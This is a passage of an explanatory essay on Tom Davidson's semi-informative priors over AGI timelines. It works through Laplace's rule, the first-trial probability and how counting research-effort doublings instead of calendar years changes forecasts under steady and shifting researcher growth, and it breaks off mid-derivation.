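# When doublings of cumulative AI research effort track calendar time

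## Counting past AI research as trials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by the usual account, at Dartmouth College in 1956. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive start from what AI systems can already do, or from how much computing power a system with human abilities might need. A few instead use only how much time or effort people had spent trying to build AGI, without success, by the date of the forecast. Each unit of time or effort counts as a failed trial, and the forecast depends on how many trials have failed and how many are still to come.

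A forecaster who reasons this way has to decide what counts as one trial. The simplest choice is a calendar year, which gives the per-year count. Another is a fixed percentage increase, such as a doubling, in the total AI research done so far, which gives the per-doubling count. Unlike the per-year count, the per-doubling count advances at a pace that depends on how many people are doing the research.

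### Laplace's rule and the 20% estimate

The method goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's sunrise problem, which asks how probable a sunrise is tomorrow if all someone knows about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one. Dividing sunrises by days would give 100% even after only three days, which is far too confident. Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing gives the same figure as Laplace's formula. These two days are called the virtual success and the virtual failure.

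No trial has yet produced AGI, so after N trials the rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applied this rule to the period from 1956 to the end of 2020, counting each year as one trial. That makes 64 failures and a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance that AGI still has not arrived by the end of 2036, sixteen trials later, is the product of each year's chance of failure: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

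Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AGI mainly to show what is wrong with doing so. The rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, so with one-year trials, a participant at Dartmouth in 1956 would have put 50% on AGI within a year and 91% on AGI within ten years. The figures also depend on the length of a trial, which has no natural value. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The early optimism still inflates the rule's estimates in 2020. The rule's only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far, but people in 1956 already had another reason, which is that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

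### Davidson's four inputs

In a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asked what a person should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly updates on the inputs to AI research (time, researchers, computing power) and on whether AGI existed yet. This deliberately excludes what AI systems have achieved, and he offers the result as a starting point for people who then weigh that evidence. He kept Laplace's idea of a constant but unknown chance of success on each trial, but allowed four choices to vary that Laplace's rule fixes implicitly: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial.

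The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson looked for a better value by asking how often comparable undertakings succeed. He listed 11 major achievements of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. Two past technologies that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of about 1/130 a year. In data from the research group AI Impacts, notable mathematical conjectures were resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. (Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought that a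 reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). For example, if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and each year counts as one trial, then after 100 years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1100 was too large. He thought the drop to 1/110 was too small, since 100 failures in a row would be somewhat surprising if the yearly chance really were 1/100. He preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and used 1 for most of his calculations.

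The natural start date is 1956, and choosing a later one matters little when the first-trial probability is low. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises the best-guess forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, adds almost 7,000 failed years and cuts the forecast to 0.22%. Davidson answered that a year in antiquity should count for less than a year today. He reweighted the early years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced them to between 139 and 220 modern trials and brought the forecast back up to about 3%. By reweighting, he dropped the assumption that all calendar years are equal trials, and the same doubt applies to the years since 1956.

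### The formula with one virtual success

With one virtual success, the whole calculation fits in one short formula. Let b be the number of virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes, 1/(1 + b), so b equals 1/(first-trial probability) minus 1. If j − 1 trials have failed, trial j succeeds with probability 1/(b + j) and fails with probability (b + j − 1)/(b + j). Suppose that n trials have already failed. The chance that the next m also fail is

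(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m).

As with Laplace's rule, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of at least one success within the next m trials is then

m/(b + n + m).

For a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299. With n = 64 failed years and m = 16 years to come, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the special case b = 1, which gives 16/81, the 20% found above. Setting n = 0 and m = b gives one half, so before the work begins, b is the forecaster's median estimate of the number of trials needed.

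| First-trial probability | b | Chance of AGI within 50 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 98% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 51% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 34% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 14% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Because b cannot fall below zero, the forecast for 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however easy AGI seemed at the start. When b is large, past failures have little effect. With b = 299, removing all 64 of them would raise the forecast only from 4.2% to 5.1%. The number of future trials, m, has a much larger effect because it is the numerator. With b still at 299 and n unchanged, doubling m from 16 to 32 would nearly double the forecast.

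The formula also gives the same probability whatever the length of a trial, so long as there are many trials. If a forecaster switches from years to months, n and m both grow twelvefold, and so does b if the forecaster keeps the same view of how long AGI is likely to take. The result, 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), is again 4.2%. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether a trial is a doubling of past research or a 1% increase in it, since one doubling is about 70 successive increases of 1%. Replacing years with research effort can change the probability, because some years may contain more effort than others.

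### Measuring research effort

A researcher-year is one researcher working on AI for one year. The number of people doing AI research in a given year is r, and cumulative effort, R, is the total researcher-years up to a given date. Suppose a new field has 10 researchers in its first year, 20 in its second and 30 in its third. At the end of the third year, r is 30 and R is 60. If the same 30 people continue for a fourth year, R rises to 90.

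The two quantities can grow at different rates. The researcher growth rate, g, is the yearly growth rate of r. The cumulative growth rate, G, is the yearly growth rate of R, and it equals r divided by R because current researchers add to the total. In the fourth year of the example, g is zero because nobody joined, while G is 30/60, or 50%. Steady growth means that g is constant and G equals g.

If trials are counted per doubling, the field's progress through them depends only on G. Going from 60 researcher-years to 120 is one doubling, and so is going from 60,000 to 120,000, though the second takes a thousand times as much work. A percentage count cannot start from zero, because the first researcher-year would be an infinite increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming that a small stock of relevant research already existed by 1956.

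### Why percentage increases

Counting each researcher-year as one trial seems simpler but gives implausible forecasts in a growing field. If R grows by 10% a year and is much larger than b, the coming year adds 0.1R trials to the R that have already failed, and the formula gives a chance of success of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Every later year also gets 9% if the research has not succeeded by then. As Davidson points out, a forecaster who counts this way would give AGI the same chance of arriving next year after a thousand years of growing but fruitless effort as after a hundred. This method also concentrates the probability in a narrow range of years, which he thought unreasonable for someone who has little idea how hard AGI is.

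His positive case for percentages comes from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the level of technology, A, rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × r × A^φ,

where δ is a positive constant and φ (phi) describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Jones argued that φ must be less than 1. At φ = 1 the percentage growth rate of technology would be δ × r, so ten times as many researchers would mean technology growing ten times as fast, whereas during the twentieth century research staffs grew exponentially and the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant.

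With φ below 1, the link between technology and cumulative effort follows in a few lines. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over all past time turns the left side into A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) and the right side into δ × R. Solving for A gives

A = k × R^(1/(1−φ)),

with k a positive constant. The level of technology is proportional to a power of cumulative effort. If φ is 0.5, the power is 2, and each 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%. If φ is −1, the power is one half, and the same 1% raises A by about 0.5%. Either way, equal percentage steps in effort produce equal percentage steps in technology.

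The argument also assumes that each 1% rise in technology, A, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Together with the power law, this implies that every 1% increase in R has the same chance too. Davidson acknowledged that the premise is "not a trivial claim", since one could as easily give equal chances to equal absolute increases in A. He chose percentages because he was unsure, across several powers of ten, how much research AGI would need, and because later 1% increases do not seem to him to bring more big breakthroughs than earlier ones. These reasons support a way of spreading uncertainty, but nobody has measured the chance of AGI per 1% rise in A, and Jones's evidence on φ covers the whole economy, not AI specifically. The equation also treats a hundred people working for one year as equal to one person working for a hundred years, so it leaves out any benefit from spreading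 research over time.

To turn a chance per year into a chance per doubling, Davidson needed a growth rate at which both counts should give the same forecast. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, on the reasoning that his chance per year describes a typical research field and this is how fast a typical field grows. That is the reference growth rate. AI research growing faster than this gets through more trials each year than a typical field would, and his central forecast for 2036 rises from 4% to about 8% when he assumes growth of 11% a year. (He also tried a third kind of trial, a percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system.)

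These comparisons all assume that AI research grew at a constant rate. But AI has gone through at least two winters, periods of reduced funding and interest, mainly in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. The number of researchers may not have risen steadily either. The per-year and per-doubling counts stay proportional only if R grows by the same percentage every year.

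## Why steady growth gives the same number of doublings every year

R grows by the same percentage every year once the number of researchers, r, has grown at a constant rate for a long time. The proof needs only a geometric series. Suppose that AI has r researchers this year and that their number has always risen by a fraction g each year, so that g is 0.1 for growth of 10%. Last year there were r/(1 + g) researchers, the year before there were r/(1 + g)², and so on into the past. Cumulative effort at the start of this year is the sum of all the earlier years:

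R = r/(1 + g) + r/(1 + g)² + r/(1 + g)³ + …

The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the ratio between successive terms. The first term is r/(1 + g) and the ratio is 1/(1 + g), so the divisor is g/(1 + g). The factors of 1 + g cancel, which leaves

R = r/g.

This year's researchers therefore add r to a total of R = r/g, which increases R by a fraction g. Next year r and R will both be larger by a factor of 1 + g, so R will again increase by a fraction g. The cumulative growth rate, G, equals g every year.

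For example, a field with 1,000 researchers that has always grown by 10% a year had 909 researchers last year, 826 the year before and 751 the year before that. The work of all earlier years adds up to 10,000 researcher-years. This year's work adds 1,000, or 10%, and next year 1,100 people will add 10% to a total of 11,000.

Over T years R grows by a factor of (1 + g)^T. It doubles when this factor reaches 2, which takes

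T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

This expression doesn't depend on the size of the field or the date, so every doubling takes equally long. If growth is continuous rather than yearly, R is again r/g, and the doubling time is ln 2/g. An annual rise of 11% is equivalent to a continuous rate of ln 1.11, or 10.4%. The growth figures below are annual rises, so the doubling times use ln(1 + g) instead of g.

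| Growth in researchers per year | Years for R to double | 1% increases in R per year | Doublings in the 64 years to the end of 2020 | Doublings in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 4.3% | 16.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 11% | 6.6 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 16% | 4.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| 21% | 3.6 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

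In every row, the 64 past years contain four times as many doublings as the 16 future years, apart from rounding. So if the growth rate is constant, whatever its value, counting years and counting doublings give the same ratio of past to future.

### How long the growth must have lasted

The series for R runs back without end, but real fields have a beginning. If research started from nothing n years ago, the series stops after n terms, and the total is smaller:

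R = (r/g) × (1 − 1/(1 + g)^n).

When the total is smaller, the same number of researchers adds a larger percentage to it, so G is higher than g. If a field starts from nothing and its number of researchers grows 11% a year, its total grows 111% in the second year. After ten years of work the total grows 17% a year, after twenty 12.6% and after thirty 11.5%. How close G is to g depends on how many times r has doubled since the start. After one doubling of r, G is twice g. After two it is four-thirds of g, and after three it is eight-sevenths. Three doublings of r take 20 years at 11% growth but 49 years at 4.3%, so a slowly growing field takes much longer to approach steady growth.

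Davidson therefore claimed that R grows at the same rate as r only "in the long run". He assumed that the two were already growing at the same rate when his count began in 1956, and described this as the usual economic assumption that the level of technology is growing steadily. The assumption also determines how much research came before 1956. If ten people worked on AI that year and their number was growing by 11% a year, R = r/g implies about 91 researcher-years of earlier relevant work. Without the assumption, the first years would contain many more trials. Counting from the end of its first year, a field that began from nothing in 1956 and grew by 11% a year would have gone through about three more doublings by 2020 than a field growing at the same rate in steady state.

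### From equal counts to equal forecasts

Steady growth makes the per-year and per-doubling counts proportional, but forecasters who use them can still give very different probabilities. In the formula m/(b + n + m), b is the median number of trials that a forecaster expected to need at the outset, so it has to be in the same units as n and m. Suppose someone accepts a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year and reuses it for a doubling. With 11% growth, there are 9.6 failed doublings and 2.4 still to come by 2036, so the forecast is 2.4/(299 + 9.6 + 2.4), or 0.8%. If they instead reuse 1/300 for each 1% increase in R, there are 671 failed trials and 168 to come, and the forecast is 15%. Anyone who changes the definition of a trial should therefore expect to change the first-trial probability too, as Epoch AI explains in its guide.

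Davidson made the conversion at his reference growth rate of 4.3% a year. He chose the first-trial probability for research effort that makes the two forecasts equal in every year for a field growing at that rate. At 4.3%, R doubles every 16.5 years, so 299 years contain 18.2 doublings. A forecaster with b = 299 for years must therefore use b = 18.2 for doublings, or b = 1,265 for 1% increases.

Converting b this way also restates the original belief in terms of research. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years of typical research growth must also think it had an even chance of arriving by the time cumulative effort had grown about 290,000-fold. Under the formula, the first doubling has a 1/19.2 chance of success, or 5.2%. Davidson gives about 6%, in a note to a calculation he calls approximate.

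### Faster growth as extra years

If AI research grows steadily at some rate other than 4.3%, each calendar year contains more or fewer trials than a year in the reference field. The ratio is

k = ln(1 + g)/ln(1 + 0.043).

(This k has nothing to do with the constant in the equation for the level of technology.) At 11% growth k is 2.48, so one calendar year of AI research counts as 2.48 years of research in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 such years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The forecast follows from multiplying both numbers in the update formula by k and leaving b at 299:

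16k/(299 + 64k + 16k).

The table compares this formula with the results that Davidson published for a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Growth in researchers per year | k | Failed trials by the end of 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, from the formula | Davidson's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 45 | 11 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 1 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% | 4.2% (per-year count) |
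| 7% | 1.61 | 103 | 26 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 159 | 40 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 226 | 56 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 290 | 72 | 11.0% | 11% |

The largest difference is about a tenth of a percentage point. Under steady growth, switching from years to research effort therefore introduces only one new number, k, into the forecast. Calculating k requires logarithms because growth compounds. Dividing the growth rates directly, 11 by 4.3, would give a k of 2.56 and a forecast of 8.1%.

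For forecasts made at the start, k multiplies the number of years, so N years count as kN. Davidson gives the example of a field that runs twice as many trials a year as the reference field. Its chance of success in the first N years equals the chance that the per-year count gives for the first 2N. At 11% growth, a person in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within 50 years at 29%, because those 50 years count as 124. The per-year count gives 14%. The date by which the chance reaches 50% moves from 299 years after 1956 to 121 years after, or about 2077.

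By 2020, much of that advantage is gone. The number of trials per year is more than six times as high at 21% growth as at 3%, but the forecast for 2036 is only about three and a half times as high. Faster growth adds future trials, which raise the forecast, but also past failures, which lower it. At 11% growth, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2020, compared with 18% on the per-year count, so the absence of AGI is stronger evidence that it is hard. As k rises without limit, the forecast approaches 16/80, or 20%, the same ceiling as for Laplace's rule.

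How much the growth rate matters therefore depends on how difficult AGI seemed at the outset. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, raising growth from 3% to 21% increases Davidson's forecast nearly fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.3%. With 1/50, the forecast rises only from 11% to 17%, because it is already close to the ceiling. His range for the researcher-based count runs from about 2%, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 7% growth, to about 15%, with 1/100 and 16% growth.

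All of these results assume that the chosen growth rate held from 1956 and will hold until 2036. Davidson's preferred 11% comes from counts of peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades, so applying it to the years before about 2000 is an extrapolation.

### How much depends on the reference growth rate

If the typical field also grew at 11%, k would be 1 and the forecast would go back to 4.2%. So the choice of 4.3% matters nearly as much as the measurement of AI's own growth.

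Davidson wrote that the reference rate would ideally be the average growth of the research efforts he had used to estimate the first-trial probability. The US figure, a stand-in for that average, is the rate at which AI research would have grown if it had kept a constant share of the national total. He also noted that growth differs widely between fields, which makes any single figure somewhat arbitrary.

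The 4.3% figure may be too low because the growth of a national total gives large fields more weight than small ones. Davidson pointed out that the 4.3% could come from a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. If small fields tend to grow faster, a field picked at random would grow faster than the total. AI was a tiny field in 1956, so a typical small field is arguably the better comparison.

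He tested this with a reference rate of 8.6%, which is near the top of the range for individual fields in the data he used. For growth of 11% and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 5.1% instead of 7.9%. The appendix table with these results is mistakenly labeled 4.3%. Its numbers fit a rate of 8.6%, for which k = ln 1.11/ln 1.086 = 1.26 and the forecast is 20.2/(299 + 101.2) = 5.1%. The same calculation reproduces the rest of the row, which is 1.8%, 3.6%, 6.5% and 7.6% for growth of 3%, 7%, 16% and 21%.

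Doubling the reference rate thus removes about three-quarters of the increase that comes from switching to research effort. If AI growth is 7%, the same change removes the whole increase. The forecast is then 3.6%, below the 4.2% from the per-year count, because the field has grown more slowly than its comparison group. To conclude that the per-doubling count gives a higher chance of AGI, a forecaster needs an estimate of how fast comparable fields grow as well as AI's own growth rate.

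### Discounting parallel work

Counting researcher-years may overstate effective work, because a hundred people working at the same time achieve less than a hundred times as much as one. They duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to do twice as much effective work in a year.

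The discount leaves the proof intact. When r grows by a factor of 1 + g each year, effective effort grows by (1 + g)^λ, which is also constant. The earlier argument then applies with the smaller growth rate, and cumulative effective effort doubles every

ln 2/(λ × ln(1 + g)) years.

At 11% growth, the doubling time is 6.6 years without a discount, 8.9 years if λ is 0.75 and 13.3 years if λ is 0.5. The discount makes doublings less frequent, but they still come at regular intervals.

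The forecast doesn't have to change either. Davidson left the discount out of his model, reasoning that it slows AI research and the typical field equally. In the formula for k, λ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels if parallel work is equally wasteful in both. If λ were 0.5 in AI and 1 elsewhere, k would fall from 2.48 to 1.24, and the forecast would fall from 8.0% to 5.0%.

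A similar condition applies to φ, which describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is 0 in AI and −1 in the typical field, a 1% increase in cumulative effort raises the level of technology by 1% in AI but by only 0.5% elsewhere. If equal percentage increases in technology have equal chances of success, k would then double, and the forecast at 11% growth would be 11.4%. Converting years to doublings therefore assumes that AI research turns effort into progress in the same way as research in general. Davidson's comparison of growth rates cannot show whether this is true.

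### Definitions under which trials speed up

Steady growth gives the same number of trials every year only when a trial is a percentage increase in cumulative effort. Davidson also modelled two other ways of counting research, and under both, the number of trials per year rises even when r grows at a constant rate.

If a trial is a single researcher-year, the number of trials in a year is r, the number of researchers. In steady growth, r rises by a fraction g every year, and the latest year contains about g × n times as many trials as the average of the n years before it. For AI in 2021, with 11% growth and n = 64, that is about seven times as many.

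Counting each researcher-year as a trial concentrates the probability of AGI in a narrow range of years. Suppose a forecaster expects 11% annual growth and sets both counts to give a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years, which matches a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year. The researcher-year count then gives a chance of 0.2% by year 50, 75% by year 121 and 98% by year 150, while the per-doubling count gives 14%, 29% and 33% by the same years. Under the researcher-year count, the middle half of the probability falls within a ninefold range of effort, which takes 21 years to cover at this growth rate. Davidson noted that counting researcher-years does not always raise the chance of success, because it makes the early years look nearly hopeless and the later ones very promising.

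He also showed that in Jones's model the researcher-year count works only for specific values of φ. If each percentage increase in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, φ must equal exactly 1, and he knew of no evidence for that. He gave the alternative that equal absolute increases have equal chances, but this requires φ to be exactly 0, since otherwise the amount a researcher-year adds to technology changes as the field advances. The per-doubling count works for any φ below 1.

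The other definition counts each 1% increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year as one trial and restarts the count every January. The number of trials in a year is then proportional to the logarithm of r. If the count starts from one researcher, ten people produce 231 trials in a year and a hundred produce 463. Within a year, each extra person adds fewer trials than the last, but one year's work does not reduce the number of trials in the next. Ten people working for ten years therefore produce about 2,300 trials, five times as many as a hundred people working for one year. The per-doubling count treats the two groups as equal because both do 100 researcher-years of work.

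Under steady growth the logarithm of r rises by the same amount every year, so the number of trials per year increases linearly. In a field that had 10 researchers in 1956 and grew by 11% a year, the number of trials per year rises from 231 in 1956 to about 900 in 2020. In the long run, the latest year contains twice as many trials as the average earlier year. Davidson thought this definition gave plausible-looking forecasts, but he preferred the per-doubling count because he could not find a simple way to connect this definition to Jones's model.

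The difference is clearest in the chance of success next year after a very long run of failures in a steadily growing field.

| What counts as one trial | Trials per year in steady growth | Approximate chance of success next year after n failed years, when n is large |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% increase in cumulative effort | Constant | 1/n |
| A 1% increase in researchers within one calendar year | Rises by the same amount each year | 2/n |
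| One researcher-year | Rises by the same percentage each year | g/(1 + g) |

After 1,000 years of fruitless research with 11% growth, these come to about 0.1%, 0.2% and 9.9%. The per-year count also gives about 0.1%, because its long-run chance is 1/n too. When cumulative effort is the measure, steady growth affects only how soon the field reaches that long-run chance.

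## How the doubling rate responds when researcher growth changes

Davidson points out that when the number of researchers starts to grow faster, the growth rate of cumulative effort R at first stays below that of r and approaches it over time, but he does not work out how long this takes. We can derive the time from the definition G = r/R. The derivation uses continuously compounded rates, so an annual rise of 11% becomes 10.4%.

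### The adjustment equation

The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. In the ratio r/R, the top grows at g and the bottom at G, so G itself grows at the rate g − G:

dG/dt = G × (g − G).

G moves toward g and stays constant when the two are equal. A change in g doesn't affect G immediately, because it doesn't make r or R jump. Only a sudden change in the number of researchers changes G immediately. For example, doubling r overnight would double G.

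Suppose that g takes a new constant value at date 0, when the cumulative total is R0 and its growth rate is G0. The number of researchers after t years is G0 × R0 × e^(gt), and adding up their work gives

R(t) = R0 × [1 + (G0/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)].

Dividing researchers by this total gives the cumulative growth rate:

G(t) = g / [1 + (g/G0 − 1) × e^(−gt)].

The formula is easier to interpret through R/r, which equals 1/G and measures cumulative research effort in years of work at the current number of researchers. In steady growth, R/r equals 1/g, so it is 25 years for a field growing at 4% a year and five years for one growing at 20%. After g changes, the gap between R/r and its new steady value shrinks at the new rate g, halving every ln 2/g years, so a field adjusts to fast growth much sooner than to slow growth.

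### A surge and a slowdown

Suppose a field has been growing steadily at 4% a year and its researcher numbers suddenly begin to grow at 20%. G, the growth rate of cumulative effort R, reaches 10% after 6.9 years, when the number of researchers has quadrupled. It reaches 18% after 17.9 years, when there are 36 times as many researchers as at the start. The first doubling of R after the change takes 9.0 years, the second 4.9 and the third 4.1. With steady growth at 20%, R would double every 3.5 years.

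For a field that slows from 20% to 4%, the same formulas apply with the two rates swapped.

| Years since the change | G after a surge from 4% to 20% | Doublings of R since the surge | Doublings if G had jumped to 20% at once | G after a slowdown from 20% to 4% | Doublings of R since the slowdown | Doublings if G had dropped to 4% at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 11.6% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
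| 10 | 13.0% | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.6% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 18.6% | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6.2% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 20.0% | 9.2 | 11.5 | 4.8% | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The shortfall after a surge is permanent, because G approaches the new growth rate from below and does not overshoot. Once e^(gt) is large, the formula for R is close to R0 × (G0/g) × e^(gt). A total that had grown at the new rate from the first day would be R0 × e^(gt), which is larger by the constant factor g/G0. The number of doublings therefore stays log2(g/G0) behind. For a surge from 4% to 20%, that is log2(5), or 2.3 doublings, equal to eight years of growth at 20%. The field still completes more doublings than it would have if growth had stayed at 4%.

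After the opposite change, a drop in researcher growth, the count ends up 2.3 doublings ahead of what the new rate alone would give. This gap takes longer to open because the new rate is low. G falls to 10% in about seven years but needs 35 years to fall to 5%. Estimates of the pace of doublings based on growth in researcher numbers will be too low during this time and too high after a surge.

Davidson explains in a note that his projection to 2100 includes such a slowdown, with the number of AI researchers growing by 11% a year until 2036 and then by 4%, close to his reference growth rate. With steady growth up to 2036, R would double about five times between 2036 and 2100, compared with 3.6 times if G dropped to 4% at once. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2036, the extra doublings raise the chance of AGI by 2100 from 11% to 14%.

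### Constant and shrinking numbers

If the number of researchers stops growing, g is zero and the formula for R becomes a straight line:

R(t) = R0 × (1 + G0 × t).

If the number of researchers grows steadily at 11% a year and then levels off, G0 is 10.4%, so R0 equals 9.6 years of work at the final number of researchers. R then grows as if that many researchers had been working since 9.6 years before the plateau. It first doubles after 9.6 years, and the next two doublings take 19 and 38 years. Once the plateau has lasted much longer than 9.6 years, doubling R means roughly doubling the time since the plateau began, and each 1% increase in R takes about 1% of that time. Progress counted per doubling of R therefore slows every year, while progress counted per calendar year keeps its pace.

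Davidson expects a plateau by about 2100. He cites a forecast by the United Nations that world population will have stopped growing by then, and a rough count of 22,000 AI researchers. At 12.9% a year, those 22,000 would become 360 million after 80 years, about 5% of the world's population when he wrote. (He excludes the possibility that AI systems add to the effective number of researchers.)

If researcher numbers stop growing, the remaining probability of AGI is spread over a very long time. Davidson calculated the chance that AGI has not arrived after a given number of years, assuming that researcher numbers grow by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stay constant. Counting doublings of cumulative research effort, the chance is 67% after 150 years, 51% after 10,000 years and 41% after 1.2 million years. Counting years instead also gives 67% after 150 years, but only 3% after 10,000. The two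 methods can therefore agree throughout the growth period and still differ by a factor of 17 in the far future. Davidson thought the long tail might suit readers who feel that counting years leaves too little probability for very distant dates.

If the number of researchers, r, shrinks at a constant rate, cumulative research effort, R, can double only a limited number of times. When r falls by 5% a year for ever, all future work adds up to r/0.05, or 20 years of work at the starting number of researchers. After steady growth of 11% a year, the work already done, R0, equals 9.6 such years, so R can grow at most 3.1-fold, or 1.6 doublings. The first doubling takes 13 years, and R approaches the limit without ever reaching it. In general, the limit is log2(1 + G0/s) doublings, where G0 is the growth rate of R when the decline begins and s is the rate at which r shrinks.

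If the decline had begun at the end of 2020, with b = 18.2 doublings and n = 9.6 failed doublings, the formula m/(b + n + m) would give a 5.5% chance that AGI ever arrives. The per-year count would give a 100% chance, because years continue to accumulate however few people are still working.

### Davidson's test of slower growth in the past

In a footnote, Davidson wrote that slower past growth would change his forecasts, but "not by too much". For example, he compared 16% annual growth throughout with 11% until 2020 and 16% afterwards.

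Slower past growth means fewer failed trials, since R has doubled 9.6 times by the end of 2020 instead of 13.7. There are also fewer future trials, with R doubling 3.0 times by 2036 instead of 3.4. Davidson called this counter-intuitive because researcher numbers grow at 16% from 2020 to 2036 in both cases. The difference arises because G responds to researcher growth with a delay. A field that has been growing by 11% a year has accumulated more work relative to its current size, so the same percentage growth in staff raises the total by a smaller percentage, and G starts at 10.4% instead of 14.8%.

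For a first-trial probability of 1/300, these two effects almost exactly cancel. The slower past cuts the forecast's numerator, m, by 13%, and its denominator, b + n + m, also by 13%, from 35.3 to 30.8 doublings. Both histories give a forecast of 9.7%. If G had jumped to the new rate at the start of 2021, the forecast would have been 11.0%, so the delay lowers the forecast by 1.3 percentage points.

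The value of b determines which effect is larger. When AGI seemed easy at the outset, b is small and past failures make up much of the denominator, so removing some of them raises the forecast. When AGI seemed hard, b makes up most of the denominator, so the loss of future trials matters more and the forecast falls. In this example, the two effects balance at a first-trial probability of about 1/280, very close to Davidson's best guess. The table also includes a much larger change in growth, from 4.3% to 21% a year, to test how far his conclusion holds.

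| First-trial probability | 16% throughout | 11% until 2020, then 16% | 21% throughout | 4.3% until 2020, then 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 14.8% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| 1/300 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 1/1000 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The directions agree with his two examples. He found that slower past growth slightly raises the forecast when the first-trial probability is 1/100 and recent growth is 16%, and slightly lowers it when they are 1/300 and 11%. In the second example, an earlier growth rate of 7% lowers the forecast from 8.0% to 7.3%. He advised readers who think growth used to be slower to pick the rate they expect from 2020 to 2036 and read the forecast from his table.

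That advice works well for modest changes in growth and first-trial probabilities near 1/300. When growth rises from 4.3% to 21%, following it gives a forecast that is too low by about four percentage points at 1/100 and too high by almost half at 1/1000. The 20% ceiling on the forecast for 2036 also no longer holds, since it requires four past doublings for every future one. In the last column of the table, R doubles 3.9 times before the end of 2020 and 2.4 times afterwards, so the forecast approaches 39% as b approaches zero.

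### Why only the end points count

Real researcher numbers do not switch once from one constant rate to another. The adjustment equation still holds when g varies from year to year, but there is a simpler way to count doublings between two dates. Because G = r/R at every moment, R equals r/G. Writing this for a start date 0 and an end date 1 and dividing gives R1/R0 = (r1/r0) × (G0/G1). Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the factors into doublings:

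log2(R1/R0) = log2(r1/r0) − log2(G1/G0).

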